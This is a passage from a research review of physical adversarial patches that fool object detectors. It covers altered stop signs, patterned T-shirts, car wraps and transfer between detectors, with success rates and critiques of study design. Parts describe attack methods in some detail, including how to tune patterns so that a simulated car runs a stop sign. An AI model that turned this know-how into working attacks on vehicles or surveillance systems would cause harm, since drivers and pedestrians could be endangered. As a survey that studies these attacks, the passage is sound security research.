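| "Sports ball" | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Untargeted | – | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The last column matters most for a car. In two photographs of the "person" sign, the detector reported a person and also, with less confidence, a stop sign, so software that looks only for stop signs would still have found one. The "sports ball" sign often missed its target because the detector took it for a cake at close range, but that still kept the detector from recognizing it as a stop sign. The detector labeled the untargeted sign a "clock" with 99% confidence between 10 and 20 feet, then a stop sign again at 25 and 40 feet.

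The faint patterns did far worse than the strong ones. The "person" version reached its target in 13% of photographs and the "sports ball" version in 27%, while the untargeted one succeeded in 53%. Chen and colleagues printed the strong signs on a photo printer and, to save time, the faint ones on a different machine, so the printer may explain a little of the gap.

The detector recognised all six signs at 60 degrees, an angle the optimisation had not simulated. The only test at that angle was from 5 feet away, where a car would already be passing the sign. The attack's failure there would matter less against a car than against a fixed roadside camera.

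For the drive-by tests, Chen and colleagues set up each strong sign in a parking lot beside a real stop sign they had bought. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a phone filming through the windscreen. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It labelled the altered ones as follows:

| Sign | Frames | "Stop sign" | Target label | Another label only | Nothing |
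|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | – | 6 ("bird") | 361 |

The detector correctly recognised the printed signs in only one of 1,217 frames, a much stronger result for the attack than the printed signs of 2017 achieved. The real sign beside each print rules out bad light or distance as the main cause. But the frames come from only three drives, one for each sign, and consecutive frames look much alike. The 405 frames of the "person" sign, for example, are 17 seconds of video at 24 frames a second. The untargeted sign was the least reliable of the strong signs indoors, yet the detector never recognised it in the parking lot. The weather on the day could have caused that difference.

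The altered sign also differed from the real one in being a print. When Lu and colleagues drove towards printed stop signs in 2017, the detector had to be closer to detect even the unaltered prints than to detect a real sign. Print quality may therefore explain some of the frames in which Faster R-CNN detected nothing. Testing an unaltered print next to the altered one would have shown whether print quality was responsible. However, poor print quality can't explain why the detector detected a person in 190 frames.

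### Posters and stickers made for YOLOv2

Eykholt and colleagues optimised their sign-sized poster and two bar-shaped stickers on YOLOv2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the videos, so this was a black-box test for Faster R-CNN. The stickers are the only true patches in these two studies. Each recording started 30 feet from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. The table shows the share of frames without a "stop sign" detection.

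| Pattern | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Indoors, the poster worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on the detector it was made for. Outdoors, the poster lost more than half of its effect on Faster R-CNN, and the stickers lost about two thirds of theirs. The frame totals for the two detectors differ by up to 19, although the videos were the same. This is odd, but the difference is too small to affect these comparisons.

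The stickers did especially badly on YOLOv2 when part of the sign was out of view, and the detector very often found the stop sign as soon as a sticker began to leave the picture. This did not happen with the poster, probably because any visible piece of the sign still carried some of the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues also noticed that all their patterns failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. They suggest that an attacker would then have to change the sign's shape, for instance by adding attachments to its edges.

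Eykholt and colleagues also tried a creation attack, putting several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. With the camera within 10 feet, YOLOv2 reported stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement strongly affected the result. The researchers call this work preliminary because they spent much less time on it, and they give no figures for Faster R-CNN.

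### Thresholds and ordinary signs

The two studies differ in so many ways that their percentages are hard to compare.

| | Chen and colleagues | Eykholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on | the same Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
| Area changed | the red part of the sign | the whole sign, or two bars |
| Threshold for Faster R-CNN | 30% | 80% |
| Outdoor video begins at | about 200 feet | 30 feet |
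| Ordinary sign for comparison | beside the altered one | none reported |

The choice of threshold can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Chen and colleagues' faint "person" sign had "stop sign" as its top label in 13 of the 15 indoor photographs, but six of those detections scored below 80%. With Eykholt and colleagues' 80% threshold, the sign would have avoided recognition in 8 photographs instead of 2, a rise from 13% to 53%. That threshold therefore favors the attacker in Eykholt and colleagues' results on Faster R-CNN, yet their outdoor stickers had a success rate of only 18.9%.

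A high threshold also makes the detector miss more signs that nobody has attacked. Chen and colleagues show four real stop signs from COCO with unusual features such as graffiti, stickers or a foreign language. Faster R-CNN recognised all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. At a threshold of 80%, the fourth would have counted as hidden.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) made some of the missing comparisons in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They filmed ordinary and altered signs from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. Their Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame. Misses of ordinary signs were therefore probably rare within Eykholt and colleagues' range of 30 feet (9 metres), unless the 80% threshold caused them.

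The YOLOv2 results show that an attack's success rate can be misleading without an ordinary sign for comparison. Wang and colleagues rebuilt Eykholt and colleagues' attack and measured an average success rate of 71.2% over nine distance ranges. But five of those ranges were beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 couldn't find even the ordinary sign, so the attack's success rate in each was about 100%. An ordinary stop sign scores 66% by the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack had a clear effect only at close range, where it hid the sign in 42% of frames between 4 and 5 metres and in 10% between 5 and 10 metres.

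### Stickers made for Faster R-CNN itself

Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were at a disadvantage because they were made for another detector. *Seeing isn't Believing* describes stickers optimised directly against a Faster R-CNN, which covered about a fifth to a quarter of the sign. In videos of a sign on a pole, taken from 25 metres down to 1 metre, these stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 75% of frames indoors and 67% outdoors. A true patch can therefore hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in most frames when the attacker has the detector's weights.

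The surroundings had a large effect. Without the pole, success rose to 91% indoors and 81% outdoors, so the detector seems to use the pole as evidence of a sign. When the researchers pasted the patterns into image files, the attack also succeeded more often against indoor backgrounds (93%) than outdoor ones (74%). Street scenes may therefore make stop signs easier to recognise, which would also explain part of the outdoor drop in Eykholt and colleagues' results. Optimising the stickers against realistic street backgrounds instead of random ones raised outdoor success from 43% to 67%.

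Disguising the stickers made them only slightly less effective, unless they had to be red. Outdoors, three of the four disguised designs kept Faster R-CNN from detecting the sign in 78% to 88% of frames, but a red design that blended in with the sign did so in only 31%.

Wang and colleagues obtained the sticker images from the researchers, printed them and tested them on a copy of Faster R-CNN with different weights. This copy detected the sign in every frame up to 40 metres and in 53% of frames between 40 and 45 metres. They suspect that the different weights explain this result. Their camera also pointed along the lane while the sign stood at the roadside, whereas earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign. Either difference could have weakened the attack.

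### From missed frames to a missed stop

A driving system does not brake or accelerate on the strength of a single frame. A tracker links detections across frames and ignores brief gaps. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe a recommended setting for video at 30 frames a second. The tracker starts to follow an object after 6 consecutive detections and gives it up after 60 frames without one. A single detection in every 60 frames is enough to keep the object on the list, so an attack with evenly spread misses would need a success rate above

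$$\frac{59}{60} = 98.3\%.$$

The success rate doesn't measure how misses are spread across frames. If a detector misses a sign in 60 of 120 frames, the rate is 50% whether the misses come in one block or alternate with detections, but the tracker loses the sign only in the first case.

Neither of the 2018 studies included a tracker, but their counts allow some conclusions under this setting. Faster R-CNN recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in only one frame, so a tracker would never have started to follow it. With the stickers outdoors, the detector missed the sign in 47 frames, too few for a tracker already following the sign to lose it, even if all 47 came in a row. For the outdoor poster, with 84 misses in 209 frames, the outcome depends on the order of the misses, which Eykholt and colleagues don't report.

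Other trackers drop an object after far fewer missed frames. Wang and colleagues list settings of 6 frames for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI, two open driving systems. With those settings, a short streak of misses is enough to make the tracker drop a stop sign.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a car would run the sign by putting their measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and brakes. They tested five combinations of attack and detector, including the stickers on Faster R-CNN, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour with ten runs each. The car stopped every time. The attacks worked best far away, and the detector detected the sign again before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

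This is good evidence that success per frame overstates the danger, but it has two weaknesses. First, the simulator dropped detections independently at random, at the measured rate. At a 60% miss rate, six misses in a row then have a probability of only $0.6^6$, or 4.7%. Real misses tend to come in streaks because neighbouring frames look alike, so the simulation probably underestimated how often the attacks would make the tracker lose the sign. Second, the result depends on how hard the car brakes. In another test with YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour and gentle braking, an unchanged older attack made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, both figures were zero.

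Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at distances from which the car could still stop. A sign's apparent size $s$ is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$, and most frames show a small sign. Earlier attacks had drawn sizes uniformly and so were trained too heavily on large, close signs. The redesigned attacks drew sizes in proportion to $1/s^2$ and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop. With these changes, Eykholt and colleagues' method made the simulated car drive past the stop sign in all ten runs at 25 miles per hour with YOLOv2. An attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in one run of ten at 25 miles per hour, eight at 30 and ten at 35. Wang and colleagues did not redesign the attack on Faster R-CNN, so it is unknown whether Faster R-CNN would fail in the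 same way.

An attack can also exploit the tracker's wait for repeated detections. Jia and colleagues designed patches that erase an object's box and create a false one slightly to the side, so the tracker follows the false box away from the object. In their digital tests on driving videos, the attack nearly always worked if it fooled the detector for three consecutive frames. The tracker then needs six detections before it follows the real object again, which takes a fifth of a second. That delay could be serious if the object is a car just ahead, but losing a stop sign so briefly is unlikely to make a car miss its stop.

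### Newer tests

Printing still weakens adversarial patches when attackers do not prepare for it. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches with the default settings of a standard software library and filmed them from half a metre away. On a stop sign, the patch lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence to 0.86 when pasted digitally and to 0.95 when printed on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000, so it was too weak to hide the sign even before printing. Averaged over five kinds of objects, confidence was 0.98 without a patch, 0.77 with a digital one and 0.93 with a printed one.

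Biton and colleagues projected the patch onto the object with a lamp-type projector instead of printing it, then photographed the result and updated the pattern from the photograph. On YOLOv3, this lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign to 0 in the view from one lens, while a printed patch left it at 1.00. On Faster R-CNN, the projected patch also did better than the printed one, but the stop sign was harder to hide than the other objects. Light from the projector spilled beyond the patch and changed the picture much more than a sticker did, so some of the effect may come from the extra light. The attacker also has to keep a projector pointed at the sign.

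Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, describe a patch that leaves a stop sign recognisable until the attacker shines green light on it or puts a traffic cone nearby. Someone who tested the sign with a detector when neither trigger was present would find nothing wrong. *SwitchPatch* also shows that a patch becomes harder to optimise the more effects it has to produce.

Researchers in 2026 have paid more attention to whether the car stops. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a defence partly through simulated drives towards patched stop signs. *RACF* (2026) reports trials with a YOLO-based car in which a patch's success depended mainly on how much of the sign it covered, so the researchers used patches covering 90% to 100% of the sign. A blank board that size might also work, so the trials provide little evidence about the effect of the optimised pattern.

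In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign using Chen and colleagues' method and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances because nobody had optimised the pattern against that model. Wang and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to brake, so a car relying on the detector alone would have missed the sign when it had to start braking.

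## Can printed patterns hide people and vehicles?

Printed clothing has hidden people from Faster R-CNN in half to nine tenths of video frames, depending on the experiment. In each case the researchers had the detector's weights. People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in build, skin colour, clothes and posture, and appear in far more settings than the side of a road. A stop sign has one shape, one set of colours and a flat surface, so an attacker knows almost everything about it in advance.

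Thys and colleagues add that a person looks different from behind and has no fixed spot for a patch, whereas an attacker can calculate the exact position of a patch on a sign. Clothing also folds, which distorts a printed pattern in ways that rotating or resizing an image does not reproduce. And because the body is round, a pattern on the chest moves out of view as the wearer turns.

### From cardboard to cloth

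Thys and colleagues avoided the folds by printing their patch, designed to fool YOLOv2, on cardboard about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of the body. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) calls this the first physical attack on person detection. In the published footage, the detector misses the person holding the board, and the team found that the board's position was important. But they did not count the frames in which the detector missed the person, so their only success rates are for patches pasted into image files. They also wrote that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

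They expected that a T-shirt could do the same job if somebody combined their method with a good simulation of clothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured the movement of real cloth instead. They filmed people walking in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, up to 8 × 16 = 128 points, and matching the points between two frames showed how far each spot on the cloth had moved. A thin plate spline, a formula that bends an image smoothly, then estimated the movement of every pixel between those points. For a pixel at position $p=(x,y)$, the horizontal shift is

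$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(\|p_i-p\|), \qquad U(r)=r^2\log r,$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the measured points. The first three terms move, stretch and slant the shirt as if it were a flat sheet, so a straight stripe stays straight. The sum adds bends around the measured points, and the stripe can curve. The researchers computed the weights $a$ and $c$ from the measured movements, and a second formula of the same kind gives the vertical shift. They applied these deformations to the pattern during optimisation, on top of the usual random changes of size and brightness.

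For the physical test, they printed the patterns on white T-shirts and filmed two or three people walking together, one of them in an optimised shirt. The test set had 24 videos with 928 frames. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothes. For comparison, they also tested two other designs, one made without the cloth model and one made with Thys and colleagues' method on the new training videos.

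| Design on the T-shirt | Hidden from Faster R-CNN | Hidden from YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 14% of frames | 18% of frames |
| Xu and colleagues, without the cloth model | 26% | 37% |
| Xu and colleagues, with the cloth model | 47% | 57% |

The best shirt hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN in half of the indoor frames and 42% of the outdoor ones. It worked in 48% of frames showing places and people that did not appear in the training videos, so the pattern did not depend on familiar surroundings. The pattern worked in 61% of frames when software pasted it into video. The team didn't test a shirt with an ordinary busy print, but the weakest design had a success rate of 14%, which suggests that a busy pattern alone does little to hide the wearer.

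These figures probably rest on few recordings. Testing three designs on two detectors takes six shirts, and if the researchers divided the videos evenly, each shirt appeared in four videos with about 155 frames. A success rate of 47% is also far too low to make someone invisible to a surveillance system, because the detector still finds the wearer in more than half of the frames, and one detection may be enough to raise an alarm.

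Xu and colleagues found that the shirt worked well against YOLOv2 up to an angle of 20 degrees and a distance of 4 metres, but success fell sharply at 30 degrees. As the researchers suggest, the main cause is probably that part of the pattern disappears around the side of the body, since a flat sign turned that far still shows 87% of its width. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not record the pattern clearly. The shirt hid a person running on the spot in 63% of frames, but a seated person in only 32%. Busy surroundings did less harm than sitting, with 73% success in an office and 54% at a crossroads.

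Wu and colleagues had more trouble with cloth. They first tested posters, taking 630 photographs at 15 locations. Their controls included a plain white poster, a crop of a Seurat painting that resembles their best patch, and that patch held upside down. The upside-down patch did poorly, so the attack depended on the exact pattern, not just its general style. A version of Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector in the poster test, losing only a little accuracy. However, none of the posters was made for Faster R-CNN alone, and the strongest was made for YOLOv2.

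Wu and colleagues then photographed one person in printed tops at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Including controls, this gave 360 photographs. Sweatshirts made for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time but worked poorly on other detectors. Average precision fell further than this success rate would suggest, because the detectors often drew several partial boxes on the wearer instead of one good one. The researchers counted a box that covered less than half of the person as a "partial success", separate from hiding the person completely.

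Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but the resulting pattern did worse than the one made without them. They attribute this to the harder optimisation. Xu and colleagues had found that the splines helped. The source of the deformations may also matter, since Xu and colleagues took theirs from footage of a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues used random ones to imitate crumpling. Neither team compared the two kinds directly.

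Wu and colleagues conclude from another experiment that printed patterns lose most of their strength because of the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing, rather than because of folds. They printed 20 COCO photographs, put paper patches on the people in them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" were flat and still, yet the patches worked only slightly better on them than the posters had on real people. A result from Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they weakened the smoothness penalty, success on YOLOv2 rose from 74% to 82% in digital tests but fell from 57% to 51% in print, presumably because the camera blurred the finer detail.

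### Covering more of the body

A T-shirt leaves the face, arms and legs uncovered, and a detector can recognise a person from those alone. Huang and colleagues therefore put patterns on up to eight areas of clothing and accessories, including trousers and a mask. They optimised the patterns against Faster R-CNN and kept them similar to ordinary pictures, so that a passer-by might take them for decoration.

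The first test used clothed, computer-generated figures in 20 virtual scenes, with 18 cameras and three light levels, giving 1,080 images for each outfit. A VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN recognised the standing figure as a person in 98% of images when its clothes had no pattern, and in 97% when it wore army camouflage. Eight optimised patterns lowered this to 7%, and three of them lowered it to 39%, while ordinary pictures in the same eight places lowered it only to 96%. Seated figures were harder to hide because the pose covers some of the patterns, and the detector still recognised them in 46% of images.

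The virtual scenes also allowed a fair comparison of methods, since everything else stayed the same. When Huang and colleagues left out the simulated stretching of the cloth, the detector recognised 66% of standing figures instead of 7%. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that deformation matters. When Huang's team attacked only the second-stage classifier, the detector recognised 18%. Attacking the region proposals as well, which Huang's team considers necessary, therefore helped much less than modelling the cloth did.

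When volunteers wore the same patterns in the real world, Faster R-CNN recognised a standing volunteer in 17% of photographs, compared with 98% when the patterns were ordinary pictures. In videos of volunteers walking towards the camera while changing posture, the detector recognised a person in 865 of 3,693 frames, so the attack succeeded in 77%. Success ranged from 66% to 85% across recordings, and dim light and motion blur made the attack less effective. In *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), printed clothes achieved up to 100% success against YOLOv2 with a still wearer and 77% with a moving one.

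Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the correct label was missing, so their success rate includes objects that were detected but mislabelled as well as objects that were not detected at all. In their example frames, the detector still draws a box around the person but labels it "dog". Software that reacts only to people would ignore that box, while software that stores every detected object would keep it.

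None of these designs solved the problem of the wearer turning. Repeating a patch all over the shirt may not solve it either, because the camera then sees pieces of several patches, and a piece may not work on its own. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested this digitally on YOLOv2 in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, using a scale where unpatched images scored 1.00. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered average precision to 0.35 when it was whole, but pieces cut at random from a tiled version lowered it only to 0.83.

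Hu and colleagues wanted a texture in which every piece would work. They produced it in two stages:

1. They trained a network that turns a grid of random numbers into a texture, rewarding it when random pieces lowered the detector's confidence. Every layer applies the same operation at every position, so a larger grid simply yields a larger cloth.
2. They fixed the network and optimised a small grid of 4 by 4 positions, $z^{\text{local}}$, to repeat like wallpaper. At each step they cut out a 9 by 9 section from a random starting point $(r,s)$.

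The entry at row $i$ and column $j$ of that section is

$$z_{i,j} = z^{\text{local}}_{(i+r)\bmod 4,\ (j+s)\bmod 4}.$$

The "mod" means that the first row follows the last. Each section therefore crosses the seams between repeats, and the optimisation makes the texture work there too. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered YOLOv2's score to 0.36, almost as far as the whole patch did.

Three people wore clothes made from the printed cloth while turning in a full circle 2 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. Hu and colleagues computed the success rate at nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged the results. T-shirts made for Faster R-CNN hid their wearers from it in 93% of frames. With a repeating texture of random colours, the rate was 0%, even at the 0.9 threshold. This is strong evidence that the optimised texture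 caused the misses, rather than bright clothing in general. On YOLOv2, the optimised shirts succeeded in 74% of frames and the random texture in 9%.

The effect depended on how much of the texture the camera could see. YOLOv2 almost always missed people who faced the camera or had their backs to it, but found them more often from the side, where less cloth is visible. A dress hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames, a T-shirt in 77% and a skirt in 29%. The success rate also fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres, where a person fills about a nineteenth as many pixels. Hu and colleagues ran the distance test only with the YOLOv2 shirt. Their 93% for Faster R-CNN therefore applies to a person 2 metres away, much closer than people usually are to a street camera.

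The three teams that optimised clothing directly against Faster R-CNN tested it under different conditions:

| | Xu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pattern is | on a T-shirt | eight areas of clothing and accessories | all over a T-shirt |
| What the wearer does | walks | walks and changes posture | turns in a circle at 2 metres |
| Confidence threshold | 0.7 | 0.5 | average over 0.1 to 0.9 |
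| Frames | 928 for all shirts | 3,693 | 192 |
| Success on Faster R-CNN | 47% | 77% | 93% |

Huang and colleagues did better than Xu and colleagues despite using a lower threshold, which made hiding harder. Likely reasons are that they covered more of the body and counted relabelled people as successes. Hu and colleagues' wearers stayed close to the camera, which must have helped. The results also differ on which detector is easier to fool. Xu and colleagues' shirts did better on YOLOv2 than on Faster R-CNN, while Hu and colleagues' did better on Faster R-CNN.

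### Patterns on cars

A car body is rigid, but it is large and curved, and a camera may see it from any side. Huang and colleagues put patterns on two real cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres uncovered. They took 120 photographs from 8 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. Faster R-CNN labelled the car correctly in 29 of the photographs (24%) and in 120 of 453 video frames (26%). It labelled the cars correctly every time when they had no patterns. In their examples, the detector mistook the patterned cars for birds. They report no test of cars covered with ordinary pictures, though such pictures had hardly any effect when people wore them.

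*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a patch for a car bonnet, designed to attack YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. It reports a 95.9% success rate on new photographs of the printed patch but does not state for which detector. The car was a toy, so the result is weak evidence about real traffic.

*Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes a car with screens on its body that switched between patches according to the camera's position. The screens were meant to hide the car from YOLOv2 across a 90-degree range of viewing angles. According to the 2022 survey, the detector missed the car in 90% of video frames. The patches also worked on other car models, but not against detectors with a different architecture.

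### Patterns that do not touch their target

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam connected to YOLOv3. The detector stopped reporting other objects in the scene, although the patch did not cover them. The patch could also hide a moving object, as long as the patch was held steady. Distant objects were harder to hide. When the patch was at the side of the picture, the researchers had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and the detector still reported objects it had found with high enough confidence.

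Lee and Kolter gave no frame counts for their demonstration of the printed patch, so it shows that the patch can work in print but not how reliably. Their summary also overstates their digital results, because it compares scores from two different confidence thresholds. They did not test the printed patch on Faster R-CNN.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) displayed patterns on a screen mounted on a moving vehicle to make another vehicle's detector misclassify traffic signs. They prepared the patterns using a network trained to imitate how the screen would look to a camera. They report successful attacks in real driving scenes.

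The pattern can also go on the camera lens. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) designed a see-through sticker meant to hide only stop signs. It hid 42.27% of stop signs from detectors used in autonomous driving, while detection of other classes stayed at nearly 80%. The attacker needs access to the camera rather than the sign, and the sticker affects everything the camera records.

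### The demonstrations of 2026

In August 2026, the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media tried this kind of attack on a roadside surveillance camera made by Flock, a company known for its licence-plate readers. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with an optimised pattern and drove it past the camera, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. The camera still recorded the Yaris, but the pattern was meant to stop the software from recognising it as a car.

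Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model paints a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. Swearingen reports that he has run about 31 million tests and found patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

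These are the maker's own figures. TechSpot's account gives no detection counts for the drive past the camera and doesn't list the 11 algorithms, so it is unclear whether Faster R-CNN was among them. Carscoops nevertheless presented the result as established in its headline, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026). A pattern that beats an open-source detector also may not beat the system that a company builds around it. Repeated passes with the optimised pattern, an equally colourful ordinary wrap and bare paint would show how much the pattern achieved. The test should also record whether the software could still read the number plate, since a plate may be enough to identify a car that the vehicle detector misses.

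The Berlin artist Simon Weckert applied the idea to a brightly patterned shirt called Digital Camouflage. Ravenscroft (2026), in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, described it as undetectable by AI video systems. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, reported watching it in action, which is evidence that it can work but doesn't give a success rate. Edwards (2026), in *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, made the narrower claim that the shirt targets YOLO and works only against "certain" surveillance systems.

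Printed patterns can plausibly hide people from the detector they were designed to fool, but not from detectors in general. Hu and colleagues designed shirts to fool YOLOv2, and the shirts hid people from it in about three quarters of frames at close range. When the researchers ran Faster R-CNN on footage of these shirts, it detected the wearer every time.

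## Does a patch made for one detector work on another?

An attacker usually doesn't have the weights of the detector they want to fool, so the easiest option is to optimise a patch on a public detector and hope it transfers. Hu and colleagues' shirts, designed to fool YOLOv2, hid nobody from Faster R-CNN, but Eykholt and colleagues' poster, also designed for YOLOv2, worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv2 indoors. The results of two 2018 studies that looked at transfer more closely differ almost as much.

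### Two conflicting results

Liu and colleagues trained a patch on YOLO, with "person" as the target class, and pasted it into the VOC 2007 test photographs. It lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 1.72, while an untargeted patch trained on Faster R-CNN lowered it to 2.90. In the other direction, a patch trained on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.70 to 0.02. Changing the dataset weakened the attack far more than changing the detector did. An untargeted patch trained on COCO lowered mAP only to 28.00 for a VOC-trained Faster R-CNN and 24.34 for a VOC-trained YOLO.

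Chen and colleagues had much less success with their stop signs. They ran eight COCO-trained detectors, including the Faster R-CNN they had attacked, on the 15 indoor photographs of each strong sign. The table gives the number of photographs in which each detector still found a stop sign with a score of at least 30%. The backbone is the network that computes a detector's image features.

| Detector | Backbone | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign | Untargeted sign |
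|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (attacked) | Inception-V2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN | ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD | Inception-V2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| SSD | MobileNet-V2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The seven detectors that Chen and colleagues had not attacked recognised the "person" sign in 60 of 105 photographs, the "sports ball" sign in 75 and the untargeted sign in 102. The untargeted sign serves as a rough control, because it was also a printed, recoloured stop sign in the same room and the detectors nearly always recognised it. When they missed one of the other signs, the pattern was probably responsible.

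### Why the results differ

One difference is that DPatch used colours that no image file can store, while Chen and colleagues kept every pixel valid and printed the result. Out-of-range colours can disrupt almost any network, so a patch that uses them may not need to exploit anything specific to one detector. That would explain why a patch trained on a different detector worked as well as one trained on the target detector. Later patches with valid colours still transferred in part, so out-of-range colours can at most explain why DPatch transferred so completely.

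Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that patterns optimised over many steps fit the source model too closely, which is why they tend to transfer worse in image classification than patterns computed in one step. But Liu and colleagues' patches transferred after about 200,000 training iterations, so a large number of steps can't be enough to prevent transfer.

Shared components don't predict the results well either. The SSD with Inception-V2 has the same backbone design as the attacked detector, yet it found the "person" sign in 11 of 15 photographs. The SSD with MobileNet-V2 has neither that backbone nor a proposal stage, and it found the sign in only 2. Three of the other Faster R-CNNs found the sign nearly every time, although they had the same two-stage design and training data as the attacked one. Training data may have mattered more for DPatch, given the result with COCO,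 but Liu and colleagues don't say which detector they used to train that patch.

Whether a patch works on another detector also depends on the attacker's goal. Each of the 60 patches in *APRICOT* is meant to make a detector report a particular object that isn't there, chosen from ten that include an apple and a suitcase. The researchers made 20 patches each for Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, and pasted them into COCO photographs. With the Faster R-CNN patches, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in 50% of cases, RetinaNet in 37% and SSD in 4%. The figures rise to 89%, 84% and 64% when any object reported at the patch is counted. In photographs of the printed patches, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD reported the chosen object in 17%, 5% and 0% of cases, and any object in 43%, 34% and 15%.

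It is therefore much easier to make another detector report some object than a chosen one. Some of those reports probably have nothing to do with the optimised pattern, because detectors often mistook square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts. *APRICOT* gives no figures for plain card for comparison, so its high figures for "any object" are weak evidence of transfer. Backbone similarity fits these results a little better than it fits Chen and colleagues', since Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both used ResNet-50 and SSD used MobileNet. But RetinaNet's patches made Faster R-CNN report the chosen object in only 14% of cases.

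For the stop signs, the untargeted pattern transferred worst, which seems to contradict *APRICOT*. However, Chen and colleagues counted success for all three signs as the detector finding no stop sign, and the signs differed only in what the optimisation aimed for. One guess is that the "person" sign transferred better because having to produce a "person" may have pushed the optimiser towards features that other detectors have also learned to associate with people, while only having to avoid "stop sign" let it use any quirk of the source detector.

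How strictly a study defines success can affect the measured success rate more than the patch does. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older designs made for YOLOv2, including those of Thys, Xu and Hu and their colleagues, on computer-rendered pedestrians seen from roadside cameras. When a detection needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, the designs hid people from Faster R-CNN in 20% to 30% of cases, compared with about 6% for plain or random patches. They hid people from YOLOv2 in 40% to 69% of cases. When the required IoU was 0.9, a plain white patch counted as a success against Faster R-CNN in 72% of cases, because few boxes fit that exactly.

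### Patches compared across detectors

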